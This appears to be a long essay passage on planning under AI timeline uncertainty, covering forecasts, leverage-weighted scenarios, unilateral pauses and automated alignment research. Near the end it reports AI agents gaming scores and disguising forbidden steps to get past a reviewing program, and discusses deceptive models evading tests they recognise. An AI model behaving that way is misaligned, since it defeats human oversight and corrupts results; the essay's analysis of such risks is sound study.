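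| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt, to Patel | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median around 2033 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil, to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
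| The same researchers | Machines that could automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |

None of these milestones is full replacement. The one in the 2042 forecast comes closest, but even there a person might improve the machines' work. The panel's definition leaves out physical work. Full replacement by a given date is therefore less likely than most of these figures suggest.

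The wording also affects the answers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to automate every occupation at about the same time. But the researchers' answers put the two events 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Only about a tenth of the researchers it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to compile its list.

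Some of the forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Christiano's one in three assumes that neither companies nor governments slow development enough to rule out superintelligence for a year. If a planner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of such a slowdown, the one in three becomes one in five. The panel's median of 2050 applies only if the milestone arrives this century. Multiplying the panel's figures together to remove that condition gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These results are approximate because the panel's figures are medians.

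The panel also decides when the milestone has arrived. The question was whether more than half the panellists would agree that such a system existed, so the date could be later if panellists were reluctant to admit it.

### Reasons for the short forecasts

In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he had told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1. In his lectures he called the risk over three years "high". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He also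 said that he based none of his figures on a quantitative model or a set of comparable events, and that every such number is someone's subjective opinion.

Much of the change followed a report that METR published on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

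In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected fully automated AI research sooner than anyone else in the group, had put only a 50 per cent chance on it happening before 2029. The report led all of them to consider 2027 likely. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the expected case. He also wonders why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own work.

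Christiano also cited a test by the Center for AI Safety, made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. He said AI systems did less than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and about 40 per cent now, according to Infobae. He considers October's mathematical results a bigger advance than those of the whole previous decade. He accepts that this pace can't last forever, but sees no evidence that it will slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

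Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. Erdil doubts that it can improve AI very much without more compute and real-world data. He told Patel that it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an intelligence explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Both think governments need a plan even if the lower figure is right.

### Which forecasters to believe

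Forecasters who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate, at least over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

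In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. According to Zvi (2026), Christiano says the most obvious mistake in his own record was expecting slower progress.

However, eighteen months of good predictions about tests may be weak evidence of when people will stop being useful. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts assume. The length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October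 than the forecasts implied. The same objection applies to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is also based on well-specified tests.

Planners may have no single best forecaster to follow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a planner who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of dates.

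Planners also have to ask whether the date that matters to them is when AI can do a job or when it actually does it. Alexander thinks it is as likely as not that ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He expects AI to surpass the greatest human experts in most fields within about four years of reaching that 90 per cent. A laboratory could therefore have an AI better than any doctor while most hospitals still depended on their staff because they were waiting for regulators or new equipment.

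In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for taking seriously a wide range of dates for transformative AI, although he thinks it is probably a decade away. One mistake he discusses is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Zvi likewise thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast 2027 scenario would allow, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

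The hospital can compare the competing forecasts with the one-third threshold. Suppose it gains its 30 only if human skill still counts in 2036. The probability of that is at least 80 per cent by the panel's figures, so the expected gain from training exceeds its cost by at least 14. By Erdil's figures the probability is above 50 per cent, and the expected gain exceeds the cost by at least 5. A manager who thought there was a 75 per cent chance of full replacement by 2036 would expect to lose 2.5. But if training instead paid back 3 a year from the start, it would cover its cost in three years and four months, and the manager would need to worry only about full replacement before then.

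## Giving more weight to the scenarios one can affect

Some planners multiply each scenario's probability by their leverage in it, meaning how much acting now can change the outcome, and give most of their attention to the scenarios with the highest products. Similarly, an election volunteer with one free weekend will do more good in a district where the parties are tied than in one where hers is 30 points behind, even if she cares equally about both.

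The hospital's choice between two training plans was already an example of this method. Slow progress was the least likely scenario, but it determined the choice because the plans differed most there. To use the method more widely, a planner has to estimate how much she could affect the outcome in each scenario.

### Which date to plan for

People who work on AI safety have argued about which arrival date for superintelligence they should plan around. Suppose a researcher thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40 per cent chance of arriving in 2040, so her median date is 2028. She also thinks the chance of disaster is 95 per cent if it arrives in 2028, because nobody will have solved alignment by then, and only 50 per cent in 2040.

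The probability that superintelligence arrives in 2028 and goes well is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. For 2040 it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The 2040 scenario therefore accounts for 87 per cent of her total probability of a good outcome, so she might decide to plan for that date. One participant in the debate thought there was a 70 per cent chance of such an AI within 20 years, but for the same reason chose to plan around a date about 30 years away.

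Planning for the futures that go well can direct more attention to scenarios that hardly need help. If the chance of disaster in 2040 were only 1 per cent, 2040 would account for 93 per cent of the good outcomes, so the researcher would give it even more of her attention.

### A weight for leverage

To correct this, another participant proposed weighting each date by its probability times p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. The formula follows from the assumption that a given amount of work always changes the odds of disaster by the same proportion.

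The odds are p / (1 − p), so a 95 per cent chance of disaster means odds of 19 to 1. Suppose a year of the researcher's work lowers the odds by 1 per cent, from 19 to 18.81. The logarithm of the odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

then falls by about 0.01, whatever the odds were at the start. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), and the rate at which p changes with L is

dp/dL = p(1 − p)

A year of work therefore lowers the probability of disaster by about 0.01 × p(1 − p). If disaster is 95 per cent likely, the reduction is about 0.05 percentage points. If it is 50 per cent likely, the reduction is 0.25 points, about five times as much. The effect is greatest at 50 per cent and shrinks towards zero as disaster becomes certain or impossible.

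| Arrival | Probability | Chance of disaster (p) | p(1 − p) | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0285 | 22% |
| 2040 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 78% |

2040 gets most of the weight, although it is less likely than 2028. But if the chance of disaster in 2040 were 1 per cent, the weight on 2040 would fall to about 0.004, and 2028 would get 88 per cent of the total.

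### When the weight misleads

The researcher's work may not affect the odds equally in both scenarios. She might achieve less for 2028 because there is so little time, or more because so few other people are preparing for it. With the numbers in the table, 2028 deserves more weight than 2040 if her work changes the log-odds for 2028 more than three and a half times as much as it does for 2040.

She can also put off some of the work for 2040. If she spends two years preparing for 2028 and superintelligence doesn't arrive, she still has more than a decade to prepare for 2040. If she starts with 2040 instead, superintelligence may arrive in 2028 before she has prepared for it. So she need not spend 78 per cent of this year's effort on the 2040 scenario, even if it has 78 per cent of the weight.

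The formula holds only for small changes. A discovery that cut the odds of disaster a hundredfold would lower the chance of disaster from 95 to 16 per cent in 2028, and from 50 to 1 per cent in 2040. When each reduction is multiplied by the probability of its date, 2028 accounts for 71 per cent of the total benefit. Someone with a realistic chance of making such a discovery should therefore want it ready early.

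A 50 per cent chance of disaster can also mean two different things. The researcher may think the outcome is finely balanced, or she may be unsure whether alignment is nearly hopeless, with a 99 per cent chance of disaster, or fairly easy, with a 1 per cent chance. In the second case her work will make little difference whichever is true. The p(1 − p) for 2040 is then 0.0099 instead of 0.25, so 2028 deserves more weight. Real uncertainty about alignment may be partly like this. Zvi thinks that aligning an AI in the middle of a race could be close to hopeless, or difficult but very doable.

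The table also treats the two dates as fixed. The participant who planned for a date 30 years away expected that in more than 80 per cent of the futures where alignment succeeds, people would have gained at least five years, either by agreeing to wait or by using a limited AI to secure a delay. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2028 to 2040 would lower the overall chance of disaster by 0.45 points, while a year of the researcher's work on the 2040 scenario would lower it by only 0.1 points. If she assumed that she had until 2040, she might neglect the work of bringing about a delay, which may be the most useful thing she could do.

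She should also use the probabilities as they are, without weighting them by leverage, for private decisions such as whether to have children or how much to save for retirement, because there she wants to be ready for whatever happens.

### Playing to your outs

Card players call a card an "out" if drawing it would let them win a hand they would otherwise lose. Suppose a player will lose on her opponent's next turn unless she draws one particular card. She should play as if she will draw it, and use everything she has on an attack that needs it, because anything she saves will be worthless if she loses. Players call this "playing to your outs".

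Someone who expects AI to end in disaster can reason in the same way. If she thinks the only hope is that an accident frightens governments into signing a treaty, she might as well draft the treaty now. But some people in the field worry that reasoning this way makes it too easy to adopt comfortable beliefs. A person may start by looking for a way to win and end up assuming that beating China will be enough, that alignment will be easier than people feared, or that a clear warning will come in time.

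Unlike the card player, a planner usually has something else to lose. Someone who drafts a treaty loses little if no government ever wants it. But a company that assumed alignment was easy, and therefore built AI faster, would make matters worse if alignment turned out to be hard.

Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity probably won't survive, warned about this in *Death with Dignity* (2022). He says that someone who acts as if a clever scheme will work, because everyone dies anyway if it doesn't, has stopped living in the real world. If humanity does survive, he expects it to be because people kept facing the facts and so could use a stroke of luck that nobody had predicted. People who rely entirely on one particular piece of luck are likely to miss other kinds.

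He also doubts that they would stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they can tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Suppose someone assumes that governments will slow AI down, that today's alignment methods will work on far more capable systems, and that companies will apply them properly. If each assumption has a 30 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. A fourth independent assumption with the same chance would bring the probability below 1 per cent.

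However, the assumptions may not be independent. *misaligned incentives in pause scenarios*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that once the world is serious about a pause, its successes tend to occur together. A government frightened enough to slow AI down might also force companies to apply the safety methods properly. If the first assumption has a 30 per cent chance of coming true, and each of the others has a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones come true, the probability of all three is 14.7 per cent.

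A scenario with a probability of 2.7 per cent can deserve a lot of attention. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if all three assumptions are true and 99.5 per cent otherwise. The unlikely scenario then gets 58 per cent of the total weight, because people can do so little in the other scenarios. It is reasonable to spend much of one's time preparing for it, as long as one remembers that it probably won't happen.

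Yudkowsky suggests judging work by how much it improves the log-odds of survival. By this measure, raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts as much as raising it from one third to one half. This may help people keep working without pretending that their chances are good. But a planner choosing where to work still has to convert log-odds into probabilities, because the second improvement adds far more to the chance of survival.

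### Several unlikely successes

Drexler argues in *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* that the odds matter mainly to spectators, and that people who can influence the outcome should work backwards from success to what it would require. He thinks avoiding disaster may take several unprecedented achievements. Scenarios that include several look unrealistic, so few people prepare for them, and he considers this neglect dangerous in itself.

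Drexler thinks that solving one problem can help with the next. Today's software has many weaknesses that a hostile AI could exploit. A superintelligence that people could steer could help them write programs with mathematical proofs of security, and deploy defences quickly enough to make an arms race less dangerous. Suppose the chance of securing the world's software is 5 per cent without such an AI and 60 per cent with it. Someone planning for success should use the second figure, because success already requires a superintelligence that people can steer.

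This is one large assumption with several consequences, which is easier to defend than assuming three separate pieces of luck. Yudkowsky writes that if the argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption worked at all, it would justify making only one such assumption ever.

Assuming that people could steer a superintelligence is useful to someone planning how to secure software with its help, since her plans matter only if the assumption is true. But a government deciding whether to let a company build a superintelligence can't rely on that assumption, because whether people could steer it is most of what the government needs to know. Even people who can reasonably make the assumption still have to consider how likely different scenarios are, just as an engineer with enough money to strengthen only one of two bridges has to consider how likely each is to flood.

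### Whether a familiar world with very capable AI makes sense

A planner could also give weight to a scenario that couldn't happen. Some people think AI can't become extremely capable while life otherwise goes on much as before. They see only two plausible futures. In one, AI progress slows down, because it reaches a natural limit or because people stop it. In the other, superintelligence makes the world unrecognisable, with digital minds and machines that copy themselves across space.

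The objection has come up among animal advocates. Some of them expect AI to make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, cheap enough to replace meat from animals. They also expect farming lobbies to keep it illegal, so the movement will still need skilled campaigners and policy experts. Their critics reply that an AI able to solve the technical problem would also be better at campaigning and policy than any advocate, and that nobody knows whether today's laws or lobbies would still have any force.

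The criticism is a good test of a plan. Anyone who expects AI to design cheap meat but still be unable to get it legalised should be able to say what would hold it back. Some plausible answers are that legislators may still be people with farmers among their voters, that elections happen only every few years, and that meat factories take time to build. Even Alexander allows for a ten-year lag between what AI can do and what people use it for.

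In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes people who expect AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything humans do. For now, they expect a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet. This would be a human-input scenario, because people's work would still improve results. It makes more sense as a period of some years than as a permanent state.

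Nobody knows how long this period would last, so a campaign that needs ten years to succeed might run out of time. An advocate could instead spend six months persuading an AI company to make its models care about animals, which doesn't depend on the period being long and might also affect the stranger future. Even if she thought an aligned AI had a 90 per cent chance of caring about animals anyway, raising that to 91 per cent could matter a great deal.

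The critics accept that ordinary campaigns make sense if very capable AI is a long way off. They also admit that it is nearly impossible to choose a strategy for the world after superintelligence. Someone playing a chess champion can predict that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her. The stranger scenarios are therefore harder to plan for and influence, even for people who think them more likely. A planner can prepare for a few broad features of these scenarios, such as a possible loss of all human control, and spend the rest of her effort where she has a better idea of what would help.

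### Stopping alone

An act that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. Vitalik observes that people who expect an industrial-scale revolution naturally want everyone to share in AI, while those who think it could destroy the world within three years want companies to stop building it. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to run would be generous if the first group is right, but reckless if the second is. A weight such as p(1 − p) measures how much attention each scenario deserves, but not whether an act would improve it.

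In late 2026 Alexander and Zvi disagreed about an act of this kind. Many people who fear AI think that anyone building it should stop, even if competitors continue. Alexander calls this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously would halt, their employees would resign, and a country that saw the danger would restrict AI even if its rivals didn't.

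Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. He thinks this probably won't happen and wants to keep a fallback, which Vitalik summarises in four steps.

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
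4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

A careful company that has already stopped can't do any of this. Stopping helps bring about the best outcome if the rest of the world joins it, but if the others race on, the company has given up the lead that the fallback depends on. *Introducing Plan A* describes the same difficulty between countries. In its scenario, the American government finds it can't control the situation while the race continues, and its analysts keep telling it that China would carry on if America slowed down alone.

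Zvi agrees that people should prepare for a world without a global pause, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks people who resign from AI companies and explain why make a pause more likely. He expects moderate protests of this kind to help even without a pause, because they make companies and governments take alignment more seriously. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the dangerous thing anyway. Building something that might kill everyone seems wrong in itself to him, though he accepts that at some point one has to weigh harms and benefits.

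Some invented chances of survival show how the choice depends on what the other companies would do.

| The careful company | Others would join a pause | Others would race on |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 70% | 70% |
| Stops for good | 90% | 50% |
| Pauses, but resumes if nobody joins | 88% | 66% |

Stopping for good is better than carrying on only if the chance that others would join is above 50 per cent. The last row is close to what Irving proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). The company would stop developing more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its competitors didn't follow. With these numbers, such a pause is better than carrying on if the chance that others would join is above 18 per cent. Irving thinks Alexander's objections apply mainly to a company that stops for good.

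A temporary pause could still do more harm than the table suggests. *ai pause will likely backfire*, an older debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that progress may partly catch up once a pause ends. Dangerous AI would then arrive later, but people would have less time to deal with it between the first serious warnings and the point of no return.

Competitors also have to know that the company has paused. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company could check the original date or the delay. Rivals who doubt that a pause is real have little reason to join it. But if the company makes its pause easy to verify, it also tells them how long they have to catch up.

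The choice also depends on how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of the fallback would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi sees several ways the chance of disaster might exceed 90 per cent, including one where companies have a workable plan but carry it out badly.

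The formula p(1 − p) gives 0.09 whether the chance of disaster is 10 or 90 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on how much good a small improvement in the company's safety work would do, and still disagree about whether the company should stop. Stopping could lose a great deal if the company's project has a 90 per cent chance of ending well, but at most 10 percentage points if it has a 10 per cent chance. In the second case, even a modest chance that others would stop too may be worth more than the loss.

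Vitalik thinks the fallback amounts to racing, however good the intentions. He reminds Alexander of his own earlier advice to prefer methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Any company can believe that it is the careful one, and if each speeds up for that reason, everyone has less time.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's answer. He says he also wants a bargain that benefits everyone, but that the better side shouldn't surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

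Pace compares the careful company to a citizen militia in a hypothetical Mexico where drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government. The citizens arm themselves to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The careful company's AI might put all of humanity at risk, which Ukraine's defence doesn't, so Pace's comparison is closer in this respect. But the government in his comparison is strong enough to stop both groups. An employee deciding whether to resign can't stop the competing companies, and has to guess whether anyone else would.

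## Which human work to do now and which to leave to machines

People can do a piece of work now or wait for machines that may soon do it faster. The crew of a spacecraft bound for another star would face a similar choice. If they left today, they would probably arrive long after a faster spacecraft that left a century later, so they might prefer to wait. But if every crew reasoned this way, nobody would ever leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated when a crew should stop waiting.

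### The wait calculation

The time until arrival is the wait plus the journey. If top speeds grow by a fraction g every year, it is

T = t + J / (1 + g)^t

where t is the number of years the crew waits and J is how long the journey would take at today's speed. The table shows the result for a journey that would take 1,000 years today, with speeds growing by 2 per cent a year.

| Years waited | Length of journey | Years until arrival |
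|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 372 | 422 |
| 100 | 138 | 238 |
| 150 | 51 | 201 |
| 200 | 19 | 219 |

Waiting another year helps as long as it shortens the journey by more than a year. At 2 per cent growth, each year of waiting shortens the journey by about 2 per cent, so the crew should leave once the journey would take about 50 years. Anyone who leaves much earlier or later will arrive after them.

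Kennedy found that, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star was about 712 years after 2006, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017). Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) revisited the question for much faster craft. Top speeds rose about 17,000-fold between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 probe in 2015, or 4.7 per cent a year. At that rate, waiting for a faster craft brings an earlier arrival only if the journey would otherwise take more than about 22 years. The probe Heller considers could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years, so it should leave at once.

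A reader of Centauri Dreams objects that spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly become faster since Voyager 1 left in the 1970s. If growth has stalled, a crew that waits for it will arrive later than one that leaves now. Kennedy allowed for this, and also thought it would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough. Centauri Dreams quotes him as arguing that overall growth comes from many fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change it suddenly. This argument is less convincing for AI, because machines that could do research might speed up many fields at once.

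### A project that machines could take over

Suppose a project would take a team of people five years, but two years from now machines will be able to do all of it in one year. If the team waits for the machines, the project will be finished after three years, two years sooner than if people did it all themselves.

The team could also start now and hand over the rest when the machines arrive. By then people would have done 40 per cent of the work and the machines would need 0.6 of a year to finish it, so the project would end about five months earlier than if the team had waited. But if the machines couldn't use the unfinished work, they would start again and finish in year three anyway. Starting now is therefore worthwhile only if someone needs some of the results before year three or the machines will build on them.

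The case for waiting assumes that the machines arrive on time. If they are equally likely to arrive in two years or ten, a team that waits for them finishes in year 3 or year 11, an average of 7 years. A team that starts now and hands over any unfinished work when they arrive finishes in year 2.6 or year 5, an average of 3.8 years. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a strong reason to start now, but the team also has to consider what else it could do with those years, and timing matters much more for some work than for other work.

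### Ord on when to do which work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers when to do work that might prevent human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like or what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that regulation mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway.

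Ord gives four reasons for doing some work early.

- Course setting: if a group is working on the wrong problem, it gains more by finding out sooner.
- Self-improvement: someone who learns a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of other people's work later.
- Serial depth: some work has stages that nobody can do at the same time, like the floors of a skyscraper.

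He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or course setting could have ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on building up people, money and influence, and leaving more of the research on particular dangers until later.

In 2014, the median expert in a survey Ord cites gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year becomes more than a hundred times larger in 26 years, but only two and a half times larger in five. Researchers can also now study, in real systems, faults that they could only imagine in 2014. For someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, Ord's reasons therefore favour more direct research and less recruiting than he advised then.

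### What later machines can't put right

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They argue that people can't leave some decisions to later AI. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can largely replace human researchers, even if the supply of compute stops growing. People would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and who owns what in space.

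Kennedy's crew only wanted to reach a star as early as possible, and could delay leaving without losing it. A country competing for stars can't wait, because if it leaves later, it may never catch up with a rival's probes that are already moving at nearly the speed of light. If whoever arrives first keeps the star, an agreement reached afterwards will be too late.

Other problems can wait only in part. Better researchers may one day find out whether digital minds are conscious. But companies may create enormous numbers of them before anyone knows, and may train them to say they enjoy serving people, so someone has to write provisional rules in the meantime. Some problems may become easier. For example, AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, report only the deal and forget the rest, which might allow agreements that governments can't reach today.

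Leaving a problem to later machines makes sense if people can still solve it when the machines arrive, the machines will be trustworthy even if nobody works on the problem beforehand, and whoever controls them will want to solve it.

1. Will the chance to do the work close before capable AI arrives?
2. Will the work affect what that AI is like?
3. Will it affect who controls the AI?

If all three answers are no, the planner needs only the wait calculation. A linguist with recordings of a dying language can probably leave the dictionary to machines. But if the last two speakers are in their eighties and nobody has recorded them, she should record them this year. A yes to any of the three questions is a reason to act now, but it doesn't show that a particular act will help, since a badly drafted law passed in a hurry may be worse than none.

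### Alignment research

Alignment research is meant to affect what AI is like, so the answer to the second question is yes. But machines can already do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to fix known faults in small models. The ten faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

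The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training has closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from being honest 60 per cent of the time to 90 per cent has closed three quarters of the gap to full honesty. Agents had to improve on three to five tests for each fault, and the overall score was the geometric mean. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third, its geometric mean is 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. An agent therefore gained little by doing well on some tests and neglecting another.

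For all ten faults, the agents' best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal on each of the seven faults the researchers addressed. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

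The comparison was unfair to the researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. But at $4 an hour for each agent, a full run cost about $960 in model use, not counting the computer time for training, while one researcher's eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Even if people would have done much better with a chance to revise, paying them to search for fixes of this kind is expensive.

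Chen and colleagues also measured what people contributed to the search. They compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no benefit from the human ideas. But both groups of agents had read the same published research. When the experimenters removed this reading from a run on flattery, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. This single run is weak evidence, but it fits the case in which machines build on people's earlier work.

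People still had to supply the tests. Agents that trained against only one test produced nothing that worked beyond that test, and they could not work on a fault that nobody had learned to measure. The agents also depended on quick feedback. In 48 hours an agent can train a model dozens of times, but it couldn't finish a single check for a fault that appears only after three days of work. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

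The agents cheated in about 2.4 per cent of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. A few agents disguised a forbidden step so that the program reviewing their plans would approve it. The researchers reported no methods from attempts they had identified as cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This suggests machines could soon do much of the routine work of aligning their successors. It doesn't show that they can find an unknown fault or judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

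*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that even agents with no wish to deceive could produce a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people make consistent errors when judging them. Examples include deciding what a model's behaviour in a test implies about how it would behave with real power, and combining many pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

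Suppose that three tests would each miss a deceptive model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. But if all three work only when the model doesn't know it is being tested, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it does know, the chance that all three miss it is about 5 per cent, fifty times as high. Assuming independence would therefore greatly understate the risk, even if each test were as good as its designers claim.

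People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving the file containing a secret test a name that reveals its purpose to the model. Later experiments expose mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover a mistake only after they had released a dangerous AI.

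The two groups' claims are compatible, because Chen and colleagues limit theirs to faults that people can already measure. An organisation could leave much of the search for fixes to agents now, and move its researchers to building new tests, assessing the evidence as a whole and finding ways to supervise work that people are bad at judging. The last is the most urgent, because people need those methods before they let machines write the safety assessments.

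### Institutions and law

The third question, about who controls AI, applies mostly to laws and treaties. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes ways to keep important decisions open until people are better able to make them. It presents these as ideas for further research and warns that many may be mistaken or even harmful.

One proposal is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. This arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

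If a century's progress takes a decade, a law that lasts 20 years would span 200 years' worth of change, so Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. Expiry suits laws that give someone power better than laws that limit it. An AI agency whose mandate lapses has to ask for it again, but if a ban on using AI to spy on voters lapses, the voters have to win it again, perhaps when they have less influence.

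Governments can also agree on rules that take effect only after a specified event. Forethought suggests that limits on claiming resources in space might apply once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments that consider this remote would give up little by agreeing. A new space treaty could also require international consent for any claim outside the solar system. It is probably best to propose this while nobody yet has much to lose from it.

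Forethought also wants to slow the intelligence explosion. Countries could limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, or require people to take part in AI development so that it can't move faster than they can. Human slowness would be useful here, but only if all competitors accepted the same rule, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If the United States promised to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty, China might agree to let it lead. Forethought argues that 80 per cent of an enormous gain is much better for a country than an 80 per cent chance of all of it.

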